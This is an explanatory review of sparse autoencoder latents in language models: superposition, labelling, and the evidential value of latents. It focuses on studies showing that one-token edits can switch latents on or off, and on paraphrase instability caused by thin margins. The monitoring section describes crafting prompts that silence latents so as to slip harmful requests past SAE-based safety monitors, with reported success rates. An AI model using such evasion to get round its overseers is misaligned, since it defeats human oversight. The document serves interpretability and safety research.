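# Adversarial fragility of sparse autoencoder latents and their value as evidence about model cognition

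## What a dictionary latent is and what it is used to show

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break a language model's internal activity into many separate units called latents. Researchers give each latent a short label, such as "deception", and cite the latent as evidence of what the model represents or is about to do. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported latents for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons among millions of others in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers disagree about how good this evidence is, partly because latents can be fragile. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found that changing one token (a word or piece of a word) can switch latents on or off while coarse tests of the model itself show little difference.

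### Activations and superposition

At each layer, a language model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token it processes. Later layers use it to predict the next token. SAEs typically take their activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, explains that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things and that whole layers are too coarse to serve as units of analysis.

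The usual explanation is superposition. It starts from the assumption that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. Let w_i be the direction for the i-th feature, "feature" being the word for a unit supposed to exist in the model itself, and let f_i be the strength with which that feature is present. The activation h is then a weighted sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

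A space of m dimensions has room for at most m directions at right angles to one another. If a model stores d features and d is larger than m, some of the directions must overlap, and measuring h along one of them also picks up part of the others, which is called interference. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that very small networks benefit from storing extra features, despite some interference, when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. With five features and two dimensions, their network kept only the two most important features when the features were not sparse. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats the overlap as the distortion that comes with any compression, and notes that turning negative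 numbers into zeros suppresses most of the interference as long as it is small.

Superposition can have a low average error and still fail completely on particular combinations of features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means that the first feature is present, and −1 means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because h is then 0, the same as when both are absent. If each feature independently appears on one token in a hundred, this happens on one token in ten thousand. The expected squared error is 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for a scheme that stores one feature and ignores the other. Three features can similarly share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. A decoder can recover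 any one of them exactly when it appears alone, but all three at equal strength cancel to zero, so no decoder can distinguish that case from one where all three are absent.

Researchers can inspect the directions in these toy networks, but in a trained language model nobody knows what the directions are, or for certain that they exist in this form. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is true of real models or merely useful. Some representations may not be single directions. Shi and colleagues point to the days of the week and the months, which lie on circles in the activations of at least two models.

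### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is an attempt to recover the directions anyway. In the notation of Li and colleagues it consists of two steps:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Multiplying the activation h by W_enc and adding the offsets b_enc gives one score per latent, and the rule φ sets nearly all of these scores to zero. The result is a very long list, z. A latent is active on a token if its entry in z is above 0 and silent otherwise. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each active latent's column of W_dec by the latent's value in z, then adds up these scaled columns and the offset b_dec to get the reconstruction ĥ. Each column is a latent's decoder direction, and all the columns together are the dictionary. Training uses no predefined list of concepts. It adjusts both matrices to bring ĥ close to h, while a penalty or a fixed limit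 keeps the number of active latents low.

Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The team counted a latent as dead if it was never active over 10 million tokens. By that measure, 2% of the smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. They call their units "features", as many people do. "Latent" is the safer word, because an SAE study has to establish whether a unit of the dictionary matches anything in the model.

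The rule φ decides which latents are silent, and three versions are in common use. ReLU, the simplest, zeroes every negative score and keeps the rest. According to *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), a latent's score is low but not always negative when its feature is absent, so ReLU lets false positives through. Shifting the scores downward removes the false positives, but then the latent understates the feature when it is present. The paper proposes JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own positive cutoff θ, sets scores below θ to 0 and leaves scores above θ unchanged. TopK, which has no fixed cutoff, keeps the k highest scores on each token and zeroes the rest. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) used it for dictionaries on models as large as GPT-4.

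The choice of rule matters when scores are close. If four latents have scores of 4.0, 1.2, 1.1 and −0.5, ReLU keeps the first three, JumpReLU with a cutoff of 2 for every latent keeps only the 4.0, and TopK with k = 2 keeps the 4.0 and the 1.2. If the score of 1.1 then rises to 1.3, the same latents stay active under ReLU and JumpReLU, but under TopK the latent that rose replaces the one at 1.2, whose own score has not changed. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), a study of SAEs as monitors on OpenAI's GPT-4o, avoided this dependence between latents by replacing TopK with JumpReLU after training, using one shared cutoff that left 64 latents active per token on average. Under any of these rules, an active latent has a margin, the amount by which its score exceeds the cutoff, and a latent with a small margin is close to switching off.

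The reconstruction is never exact. The difference h − ĥ is called the error term, or dark matter, and no latent or label describes what it contains. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which left up to 35% in the error term. Larger dictionaries reduce this share, but perhaps only up to a point. Shi and colleagues report a fit by Engels and co-workers to Google's Gemma 2 9B in which the unexplained share levels off near 19%, though that figure extrapolates beyond any dictionary they measured. The error is also partly systematic. Engels and co-workers could predict its size from the activation with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95 (1 would be perfect), and larger dictionaries mostly reconstructed activations poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. What the error term contains can also affect behaviour considerably. Sharkey and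 colleagues note that when reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents replaced GPT-4's own activations, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### How a latent gets its label

Training produces numbered latents without names. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent is most active, and look for what they have in common. They often use a second language model for this last step. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the 20 passages in their dataset that most activated each latent. For latent 31164353 of the largest dictionary, these passages all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, which became the latent's label.

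Templeton and colleagues then checked whether the label also fit activations below the highest-ranked ones. They had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly a thousand activations for each of four latents on a scale from 0 (the concept is irrelevant to the passage) to 3 (the concept cleanly identifies it). Strong activations fit their labels very well, but weak ones fit less well. The bridge latent, for example, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

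All of this evidence comes from passages on which the latent was active, so it bears on specificity (the probability that the concept is present given that the latent is active) but hardly at all on sensitivity (the probability that the latent is active given that the concept is present). A ranking of top-activating texts leaves out every passage about the bridge on which the bridge latent was inactive, however many such passages exist. Templeton and colleagues concede that they had more difficulty measuring sensitivity, because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias and because a latent may stand for something narrower than its label. As a basic check, they fed the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activation in each. This is reassuring, but only for one very concrete latent.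 Shi and colleagues describe a failure of sensitivity in Gemma 2 2B, where a latent for words that begin with S is inactive on the word "short" because a separate latent for that word is active instead.

Top-activating texts can also mislead about what a unit responds to. In a 2021 experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Bolukbasi and co-workers showed annotators the sentences that most activated single coordinates of BERT, an older language model. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. One coordinate received three confident but incompatible descriptions, depending on which body of text the sentences came from. These were coordinates of a model rather than SAE latents, but the labelling method was the same, and the results suggest that a persuasive label is weak evidence that the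 unit behind it is real.

### Four claims that rest on latents

People cite latents in support of four different claims, and a defect that ruins one of the claims may hardly touch another.

In a presence claim, a researcher concludes from an active latent that a concept is present in the model's activation. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. It was also active on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. When this latent is active on a line of code, it is reasonable to conclude that the model's activation carries the information that something is wrong with the code, but no more than that. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and that a latent for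 dangerous AI might be active merely because the model is explaining that it was trained to be harmless.

An absence claim infers from a latent's inactivity that the concept is absent. For example, someone might run a program through the same model, see that the code-error latent stays inactive throughout, and conclude that the model detected no bug. Such claims need high sensitivity, which labelling does not measure. Suppose a latent is active on 60% of the texts that contain a concept and on 1% of those that do not. Activity is then 60 times as probable if the concept is present as if it is absent, and a likelihood ratio of 60 is strong evidence. Inactivity is only about 2.5 times as probable if the concept is absent (99% against 40%), which is weak evidence.

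The dictionary may also lack a latent for a concept that the model represents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They note that a model can also express a concept through a combination of latents. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. They also say they have not shown that the code-error latent covers all errors. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, would rely on absence claims if it cited an inactive "deception" latent.

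To show that a concept contributed to a behaviour, researchers have to change the latent and measure the effect. Templeton and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They then set active latents to zero one at a time and measured how much each change weakened the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The latents with the largest effects included ones for Bryant, California and capitals. The ten most active latents included only three of the ten with the largest effects, and the California latent ranked 97th by activity across the prompt. The team calls the example somewhat cherry-picked.

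The last, more modest use of an active latent is as a lead, a reason to investigate something that nobody had thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it said it had, although a model of its design cannot do so. Among the latents active just before the reply was one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. That alone proved little, but it suggested an experiment. When they forced the latent to twice its maximum value, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. A lead can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, provided that a different kind of test follows.

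Shi and colleagues offer a finer scale for claims about features, with six levels. The lowest requires only that some method can read the feature from the activation. Higher levels include successful intervention on the feature, and the highest requires an account of the computation that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. Presence claims belong near the bottom and causal claims on the fifth level. Absence claims and leads have no level of their own, because every level concerns something found.

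One position on fragility is that searching for the most disruptive token produces inputs unlike those on which people actually read latents. On this view, the search's success does not make readings on natural text (text that nobody selected or altered with the latents in mind) less reliable. Sharkey and colleagues cite a similar view about saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that mattered most to a network's output. Freiesleben and König argued in 2023 that adversarial examples do not truly undermine such maps, because the examples are too unlike real problems of interpretation.

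Li and colleagues take the opposing position that latents which change this easily do not faithfully track the concepts in their labels, and might be ill-suited to monitoring and oversight without further denoising or post-processing. They suggest that attacks like theirs could help identify the unreliable latents and filter them out, and they do not treat their findings as a reason to reject SAEs.

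## How far one changed token moves the latents

Li and colleagues measured how much the list of active latents changes when a search swaps one token of a text for the most disruptive replacement it can find. The first version of their study, *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025), tested two models, allowed some edits of three tokens and gave exact figures for most results. The revised version, published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, limited every edit to one token and added a third model, two datasets and two controls.

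The three models are Google's Gemma 2 at 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3 at 8 billion. The Gemma dictionaries use JumpReLU and come from the open collection described in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). The Llama dictionary uses TopK. The main results are for layer 30 of 42 in the larger Gemma, with a dictionary of about 131,000 latents. The other combinations followed similar trends.

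### Two distances and four tests

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Overlap compares their latents. If I_k(A) is the set of the k most active latents on text A, then

overlap(A, B) = |I_k(A) ∩ I_k(B)| / k

and the distance between the two sets is 1 − overlap. If k is 50 and 12 latents appear in both sets, the overlap is 24%. For a single latent, the distance is 1 if it is active on one text and silent on the other, and 0 otherwise.

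Every test starts from a text x₁ and uses a gradient-guided search to change one token. The search tries to move the latents as far as possible from those of x₁ in an untargeted test, or as close as possible to those of an unrelated text x₂ in a targeted test. Either test can apply to the whole list of active latents (the population level) or to one chosen latent, which the search tries to switch on or off (the individual level). For a text of n tokens, the search runs n + 1 times, once for each position and once for a token added at the end. The published figures are averages over these runs, so they understate what a real attacker could do by keeping only the best run.

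The texts are 5 to 30 tokens long. AdvBench supplies harmful requests, which Li and colleagues paired with harmless ones. AG News supplies business and sports headlines, and SST2 supplies positive and negative snippets of film reviews. ChatGPT generated the sentences in the fourth dataset, *Art & Science*. For each combination of dataset, model and dictionary, the team selected 200 pairs whose overlap was below 30% before the attack (35% for the smaller Gemma), because they wanted to attack a dictionary only where it clearly distinguished the two texts. Each dictionary therefore has its own set of pairs, so small differences between models mean little.

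After each text, the team added the words "The previous sentence is about" and read the latents only at the end of this instruction, where the model is about to name the subject. The changed token is therefore usually several tokens back, and it can affect the latents only through what the model carries forward from it. The shared instruction may also explain why unrelated texts have so many latents in common, with an average overlap of 31% to 33% in the first version.

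### What the search achieved

In the untargeted test, changing or adding one token reduced the overlap with the original text to roughly 20–30%. By this measure, the altered text was no more similar to the original than an unrelated sentence would be. In the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views", the search replaced "Depot" with "UITableView", a name from Apple's programming tools, which reduced the overlap to 23.8%. Adding "MyBatis", the name of a software library, to a request for a threatening letter reduced it to 20.2%.

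In the targeted test, changing one token nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. For example, a request for a tutorial on insider trading shared 28.7% of its latents with a question about how analogue watches work. After the search replaced "commit" with "Ethereum", the request shared 57.9%.

The first version reports a smaller effect for the same kind of edit. Replacing one token raised the overlap with the target text from roughly 32% to 42% in Llama and from 30% to 40% in Gemma, relative increases of 29% and 32%. Adding three tokens at the end gave relative increases of 69% to 75%. The revised version uses pairs with less initial overlap, which leaves more room for a rise, but "nearly doubles" is probably the upper end of what replacing one token does on average.

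In the larger Gemma, adding one token at the end removed more of the original list at layer 40 (94%) than at layer 10 (78%). Targeted edits reached less overlap with the target text at layer 40 (39%) than at layer 10 (65%), although the overlap before the edits was also lower at layer 40 (16% against 47%). Li and colleagues suggest that deeper layers hold more abstract and distributed representations, which a few tokens can disrupt more easily than they can steer toward a target.

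At the individual level, the search could switch more than 60% of the chosen latents on or off, and it succeeded about 90% of the time when the aim was to silence a latent. Replacing "to" with "mycelium" in the headline "Colgate to cut workforce" moved one latent from 4th place in the ranking to 1,247th. Replacing "Write" with "look" in a request for a guide to cyberstalking moved another from 17,812th to 22nd.

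These high rates come from the targeted tests, and they depend heavily on which latents the team chose. The first version reports each case separately, for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on two datasets:

| Latents chosen | Aim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Silent on the original, among the most active on the unrelated text | Switch on | 56–64% |
| Active on the original, among the least active on the unrelated text | Silence | 82–95% |
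| Most active on the original | Silence | 23–34% |
| Lowest scores on the original | Switch on | 0% |

The third row matters most for everyday use, because someone who reads an SAE usually starts with the most active latents. The search silenced these in only a quarter to a third of attempts. Li and colleagues suggest that some of them are active on almost every text. The strongest latents probably also have large margins, whereas the second row can include any latent that is active on the original text, however weakly. In the same experiments, untargeted replacements removed 74% to 85% of the whole list. Since searches aimed at a single top latent usually fail, much of this turnover is probably among the lower-ranked latents.

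The complete failure in the last row may have occurred because the tested latents started too low in the ranking. They had the lowest of about 131,000 scores, so a single token would have had to lift them past nearly the whole dictionary. This explanation is simpler than that of Li and colleagues, who attribute the failure to dead latents. Theirs is doubtful for these dictionaries, because Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries of the same width on Gemma 2 9B and found few dead latents in either, even though they counted a latent as dead if it was active on fewer than one token in ten million. If the low ranking is the cause, the failure is mildly reassuring, because it means that one token cannot activate an arbitrary latent on an arbitrary text. But a latent that an attacker would care about, such as one for fraud, may not be anywhere near the bottom of the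 ranking.

### Did the model change as well?

If the changed token altered the model's activation as drastically as it altered the latents, the shift in the latents would reflect a real change in the model. Li and colleagues checked this with linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to read one concept from activations. They trained one for each model and dataset, to detect whether a request is harmful, whether a headline concerns business, whether a review is positive, or whether a sentence concerns art and the humanities. Each probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. The team then ran each probe on 600 altered texts and counted how often it missed the concept. The miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, for film reviews in the smaller Gemma, and did not rise in four of the twelve cases.

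So a simple classifier could still detect the concept that defined each dataset after the texts were altered. This is a much weaker result than showing that the activations did not change. Each probe only classifies a whole text as having the concept or not, and "Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views" is still recognisably a business headline. A linear probe also reads only one direction, so the activation could change greatly in every other direction, and lose the company's name, without changing the probe's output.

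The comparison between probe and dictionary is also uneven, because both were tested on tokens selected to disrupt the dictionary's latents. A fair comparison would run the same search against the probe.

The first version used another check. Li and colleagues let the model complete the sentence "The previous sentence is about", then asked GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, whether the completions before and after the edit had the same main topic. They did in 93% to 100% of cases. This check had one advantage over the other, because the model begins its answer at the position where the team read the latents, so the check tests what the model does with that activation. But a shared main topic is a coarse criterion, and the team had also used this check to decide how many tokens an edit could change, which partly explains the high pass rate. In one failure, the search added "differential geometryDegrees"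 to a sentence about a statue of a civil rights activist, and Gemma answered that the sentence was about differential geometry. New latents in that case would have accurately reflected what the model took the sentence to be about.

To see what happens without an attacker, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini for 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym. The average overlap with the original was between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and dictionary, so a harmless wording change altered about 30% of the list. Yet none of the individual latents they tracked changed state in any of the three models.

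The two results are compatible because the tracked latents were those with the highest and lowest scores on the original text. A synonym is unlikely to deactivate the strongest latent or activate the weakest one out of 131,000. The changes in the list happened somewhere between these extremes, where Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, later found that small margins predict which latents drop out under paraphrase. The zero suggests that the top of the list is stable but is no evidence about the rest of it. The 30% is not necessarily all error, since a latent that responds to a particular word should stop activating when that word is gone.

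A transfer test helps compare the synonyms with the full attack. In the first version, the team took tokens that the search had found on one model and inserted them in the same texts for the other. These tokens removed 41% to 45% of the original list, compared with 80% to 89% on the model they were chosen for. The datasets differ from those of the synonym test, so the comparison is rough, but an out-of-place token seems to disturb the latents considerably even when the search didn't target that dictionary. About half of the full effect depends on the search having access to the right model and dictionary.

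### One token can change the meaning

Nobody can measure meaning directly, so the study assumes that edit distance tracks it. Let d_x be the edit distance between two texts and d_c the distance between their meanings. The assumption is that two constants L₁ and L₂, both greater than 0, satisfy

L₁ · d_x ≤ d_c ≤ L₂ · d_x

for every pair of texts. Li and colleagues justify it by observing that small changes to an input usually shift its meaning only slightly. If that is right, a one-token edit that replaces most of the latents is a fault in the dictionary.

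Constants L₁ and L₂ that satisfy the inequality exist for any finite collection of texts in which no two have exactly the same meaning, because L₁ can be as small and L₂ as large as the collection requires. The argument also needs L₂ to be small, which is impossible in ordinary language because adding "not" to "the drug is safe" changes one token and reverses the meaning. L₁ has to be close to zero, because a good paraphrase may change every word and almost none of the meaning. With constants so far apart, edit distance is a poor guide to how much the latents should change.

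*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) argues that human judges may call two sentences "similar" because they differ by only a few words, even when the meanings differ, and that researchers should ask explicitly whether an edit preserves the meaning. Many of the edits fail that test. For example, "Office UITableView" is not a company, and a request for a tutorial on how to "Ethereum insider trading" no longer quite makes sense.

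This objection is strongest against the untargeted results, where the search has no target text to match. The targeted results look harder to dismiss, because garbling a sentence about insider trading doesn't turn it into a question about watches. But some of the tokens the search chose belong to the subject of the target text. In the first version, the search had to make a sentence about Islamic architecture resemble one about autonomous vehicles, and it added "UAV AMC algorithms". A UAV is a drone, and a text that mentions drones and algorithms should activate some of the same latents as a text about self-driving cars. In another pair, the search replaced "sales" in the headline "Federated sales decline in August" with "defenses", a common word on the sports pages, and the overlap with a sports headline rose from 27.1% to 61.3%.

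### A new token brings its own latents

Even an edit that otherwise preserves meaning adds a new token, and some latents respond to that token itself. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that a single token is enough to activate 76% of the latents in one layer of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that a single word and its variants dominate only 1.48% of the latents in GPT-2 Small, under deliberately strict criteria. Most latents that one token can activate therefore have other triggers as well.

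Whether such a response is a mistake depends on the label. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected latents that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, which is how earlier work had identified "reasoning" latents. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each latent into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active, depending on the model, layer and dataset. These responses are false positives if the label is "reasoning", but correct if it is "words such as *wait* and *therefore*". Ma and colleagues measured each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, including on the inserted tokens, so their result is not directly comparable with readings taken several tokens later.

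The overlap measure overstates how much new latents disrupt the original ones. The list always holds k latents, so each new one that enters displaces another. Suppose k is 50 and a new token activates 20 strong latents without affecting any of the original 50. The overlap falls to 60%, even though all 50 could still be active under JumpReLU. The measure also weights every latent on the list equally, so losing the weakest counts as much as losing the strongest.

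Silencing an individual latent under JumpReLU avoids this problem, because newly active latents cannot displace it. The best example is a case study on Gemma 2 9B, whose dictionaries use JumpReLU. Li and colleagues picked two latents from Neuronpedia, a website that displays latents with their labels and top-activating texts, and measured them directly on the tokens where they were most active, without the added instruction. One latent responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". Its top text describes a stabbed man who "managed to grab a radio which he hurled against a post". When the search changed "stabbed several times" to "stabbed Mesozoic times", the latent no longer activated on "hurled".

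Here the word that the latent is supposed to detect and the clause around it are unchanged. An unrelated geological term earlier in the sentence should not stop the latent from detecting that somebody threw something. This is close to a plain failure of sensitivity, and neither the change in meaning nor the appearance of new latents explains it well. But the case study covers only two latents, chosen for illustration, and gives no success rate. The latent's label may also be wrong. The latent was also active on "radio" and "post" in that sentence, which suggests that it tracks something broader than verbs of sudden movement, and possibly something that "Mesozoic" does affect.

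### Monitoring

Li and colleagues are mainly worried about oversight. They describe a user who writes prompts that manipulate latents to get around a model's refusals, or to make a harmful request look benign to an SAE-based safety system. In their introduction they call current SAEs too fragile for reliable monitoring, but in the discussion section of the revised version they add that the findings "should not be read as a verdict against SAEs". They would filter out unreliable latents after training. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) instead tries to solve the problem during training, by masking random tokens before the text enters the language model so that the SAE relies less on particular words occurring together.

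The warning and the reservation are compatible, because a monitor has to work against people trying to defeat it, and many other uses of latents do not. For a monitor that depends on one latent being active, a success rate of about 90% in silencing chosen latents is alarming. Whether the edit also garbles the sentence matters little, as long as the model still complies with the request.

However, the experiments do not include a working monitor or test whether the model still gives harmful help after the edit. The attacker also has full access to the model and the dictionary, and reads the latents at a single position. A monitor could instead take each latent's highest value over the whole text, and the attacker would then have to silence the latent at every position. The probes detected the altered harmful requests almost as well as the originals, with at most 2.3 points more misses, so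 a monitor built on them would have caught nearly all of these attacks. The experiments do not test tokens chosen to mislead the probes.

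## Why latents can change when the model's activation barely does

Changing a token affects the latents in two steps. The language model computes a new activation, and the encoder then turns that activation into a new list of active latents. A large change in the list could come from a large change in the activation, or from a small one that the encoder magnified. The probes Li and colleagues used cannot distinguish these cases, because they show that one broad concept remained readable, not how far the activation moved.

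### How the encoder magnifies a small shift

The scores change smoothly. If the activation moves by a distance d, a latent's score can change by at most d times the length of that latent's row in the encoder matrix. The abrupt change happens when the cutoff is applied to the scores.

Under ReLU, a latent's value falls gradually to zero as its score does, but under JumpReLU it drops to zero as soon as the score falls below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 2, a score that falls from 2.01 to 1.99 changes the latent's value from 2.01 to 0. TopK is just as abrupt, and its cutoff also depends on the scores of other latents.

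This competition is delicate when two latents have nearly parallel directions, because an activation that lies close to both gives them nearly equal scores. Two dimensions are enough to show it. Take a dictionary of two latents with k = 1 and no offsets, in which the encoder and decoder use the same directions:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (0.95, 0.31)

The activation h = (1.00, 0.16) gives latents 1 and 2 scores of 1.000 and 0.9996, so only latent 1 is active. If a changed token moves the activation to (1.00, 0.17), the scores become 1.000 and 1.0027, so latent 2 is active instead. The activation has moved by 1% of its length, but the overlap in active latents has fallen from 100% to zero. A linear probe along (1, 0) gives 1.00 for both activations.

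The reconstruction also jumps, from (1, 0) to about (0.95, 0.31), which is 31 times as far as the activation moved. The two reconstructions have similar errors, 0.16 and 0.15, so training barely favours one over the other. The usual objective doesn't reward keeping the same latent when the wording changes. The swap matters little to a reader if the label changes from "bridges" to "suspension bridges", but it matters a good deal if the label changes from "fraud" to "bookkeeping".

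JumpReLU would usually prevent this particular flip because its latents don't compete for places. With a cutoff of 0.9 for both latents, both would be active before and after the change. But the cutoff is still hard, and if it were 1.001, latent 1 would be inactive throughout and latent 2 would switch on.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes an objective with an added penalty on the squared values of the latents. It includes a Lipschitz stability theorem, under which the ideal latent values for this objective change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the activation. Some of the instability therefore seems to depend on the encoder's design. But the theorem only limits how much a latent's value changes, so a small change in the activation can still switch off a latent whose value is very small.

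The flip in the worked example also depends on an activation that starts almost exactly on the boundary. At (1.00, 0.05) the scores would be 1.000 and 0.966, and a shift of 0.01 would not cause a flip. So how much this mechanism matters in practice depends on how often real latents are as close to being replaced as the one in the example.

### How close real latents are to the cutoff

Huang and colleagues measured this for paraphrases. In symbols, the margin of latent i is its score s_i minus its cutoff c_i:

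m_i(h) = s_i(h) − c_i(h)

Under TopK, c_i is the kth highest score among all the other latents, which for an active latent is the best score that missed the list. A paraphrase gives a new activation h′ and changes the margin by some amount η_i. The latent drops out when

m_i(h′) = m_i(h) + η_i < 0

If paraphrases shift the margins of different latents by similar amounts, latents with thin margins should drop out more often.

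The main experiments used TopK dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the team checked by hand that they preserved the meaning. The team measured sensitivity, defined here as the probability that a latent active on the original text is also active on the paraphrase. They measured it separately for rare latents (active on 0.5% to 5% of activations) and common ones (active on at least half).

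Larger dictionaries usually come with a larger k, so the team separated the two by training every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of k, three times each. The value of k made nearly all the difference:

| k | Sensitivity of rare latents | Texts with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

A near-tie here means that the lowest score on the list and the highest score off it differ by less than 0.01. Average sensitivity differed by only 1.9 points between dictionary sizes. The largest dictionary's reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as k rose from 32 to 128, so a researcher who chose k by reconstruction error alone would choose the dictionary whose rare latents are the least reliable. Common latents were much more reliable, with a sensitivity of 0.956 even in the largest dictionary at k = 128.

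Part of this decline probably occurs because a larger k adds lower-scoring latents to the average, where each counts whenever it is active. A latent that ranks among the top 32 is not necessarily less reliable in a dictionary that keeps the top 128.

The margins predicted which latents dropped out. Huang and colleagues sorted the cases from the largest dictionary into eight equal groups by margin. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest from it. The latents in the farthest group had an average rank of 10 out of 128. Even in the fifth group, 44.7% dropped out, though the average rank there was 56.

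The prediction also held at other layers of GPT-2. The AUROC was 0.728 at layer 8 and between 0.747 and 0.850 at six other layers. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen latent that dropped out had a thinner margin than a randomly chosen one that stayed, so 0.5 is chance.

The 94.1% is probably too high for latents that were really active. The eight groups hold 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 pairs of texts. They therefore seem to include latents that TopK selected with negative scores, which this type of dictionary sets to zero anyway. The relationship across the groups is also steep enough to imply an AUROC of about 0.90, well above the 0.728 for the same layer.

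A smaller check on a JumpReLU dictionary avoids this problem. It covers 9,174 active latents on 148 pairs of texts, using a public dictionary for layer 14 of Gemma 2 9B:

| Margin on the original | Dropped out | Average margin, original | Average margin, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.196 | 61.8% | 0.10 | −0.34 |
| 0.196 to 0.546 | 48.5% | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| 0.546 to 1.411 | 28.6% | 0.94 | 0.54 |
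| 1.411 to 3.131 | 11.3% | 2.13 | 1.68 |
| 3.131 to 7.584 | 3.8% | 4.70 | 3.95 |
| Above 7.584 | 1.5% | 16.46 | 15.50 |

The average margin fell by similar amounts in the first four groups, between 0.38 and 0.45. But latents in the top row started closer to the cutoff than those in the fourth, and they dropped out more than five times as often. This is good evidence that many of the losses are due to the cutoff itself. Over the whole table, about 24% of active latents dropped out.

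### What the repair shows

If thin margins cause the losses, training that protects latents near the cutoff should reduce those losses. Huang and colleagues tried the simplest approach, training a dictionary to widen the gap at the cutoff, and it failed. The share of near-ties halved, but the reconstruction error rose from 0.88 to 3.58 and the sensitivity of rare latents fell by 15.6 points.

Their own method, pairwise rank stabilization, is meant to preserve the order of the scores without changing the gap. For each latent that is active on a text, training penalizes the encoder unless the same latent's score on a paraphrase exceeds a smoothed average of the eight highest scores that missed the list by at least 0.01. On texts not used to design the method, the sensitivity of rare latents rose by 8.83 points, from 0.467 to 0.555. Reconstruction error hardly changed (0.880 to 0.888), and near-ties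 were as common as before.

The repair changed only the SAE. GPT-2 computed the same activations for the same texts, so those activations already contained the information the repaired latents responded to, and the original encoder had missed it. The gain was modest, since 44.5% of rare latents still dropped out, but it is direct evidence of an encoder fault.

Some of the gain may also come from latents that are active more often. In a separate comparison, the repair raised the share of rare latents that stayed active on the correct paraphrase from 69.0% to 75.5%, but it also raised their activity on a paraphrase of an unrelated text from 45.2% to 50.7%. The difference between the two, which measures whether a latent responds specifically to the right text, barely changed. The method also didn't carry over well to other models. It added 1.7 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B and subtracted 0.8 for Gemma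 2 9B.

These measurements also differ from how people normally read latents. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text into one vector before encoding it, although they had trained the dictionaries on single tokens. Averaging might hide some changes and create near-ties that no single token has. They also leave open whether a human concept is lost when a latent drops out.

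A margin predicts how a latent responds to a shift in the activation, but it does not explain the shift. Rewriting a sentence may shift the activation quite far.

### Interference inside the model

A small change to the input can also produce a large change in the model itself, before any SAE is involved. One proposed reason is the interference that comes with superposition. Suppose the model reads feature j by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction w_j, which has length 1. The result is

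w_j · h = f_j + Σ f_i (w_j · w_i)

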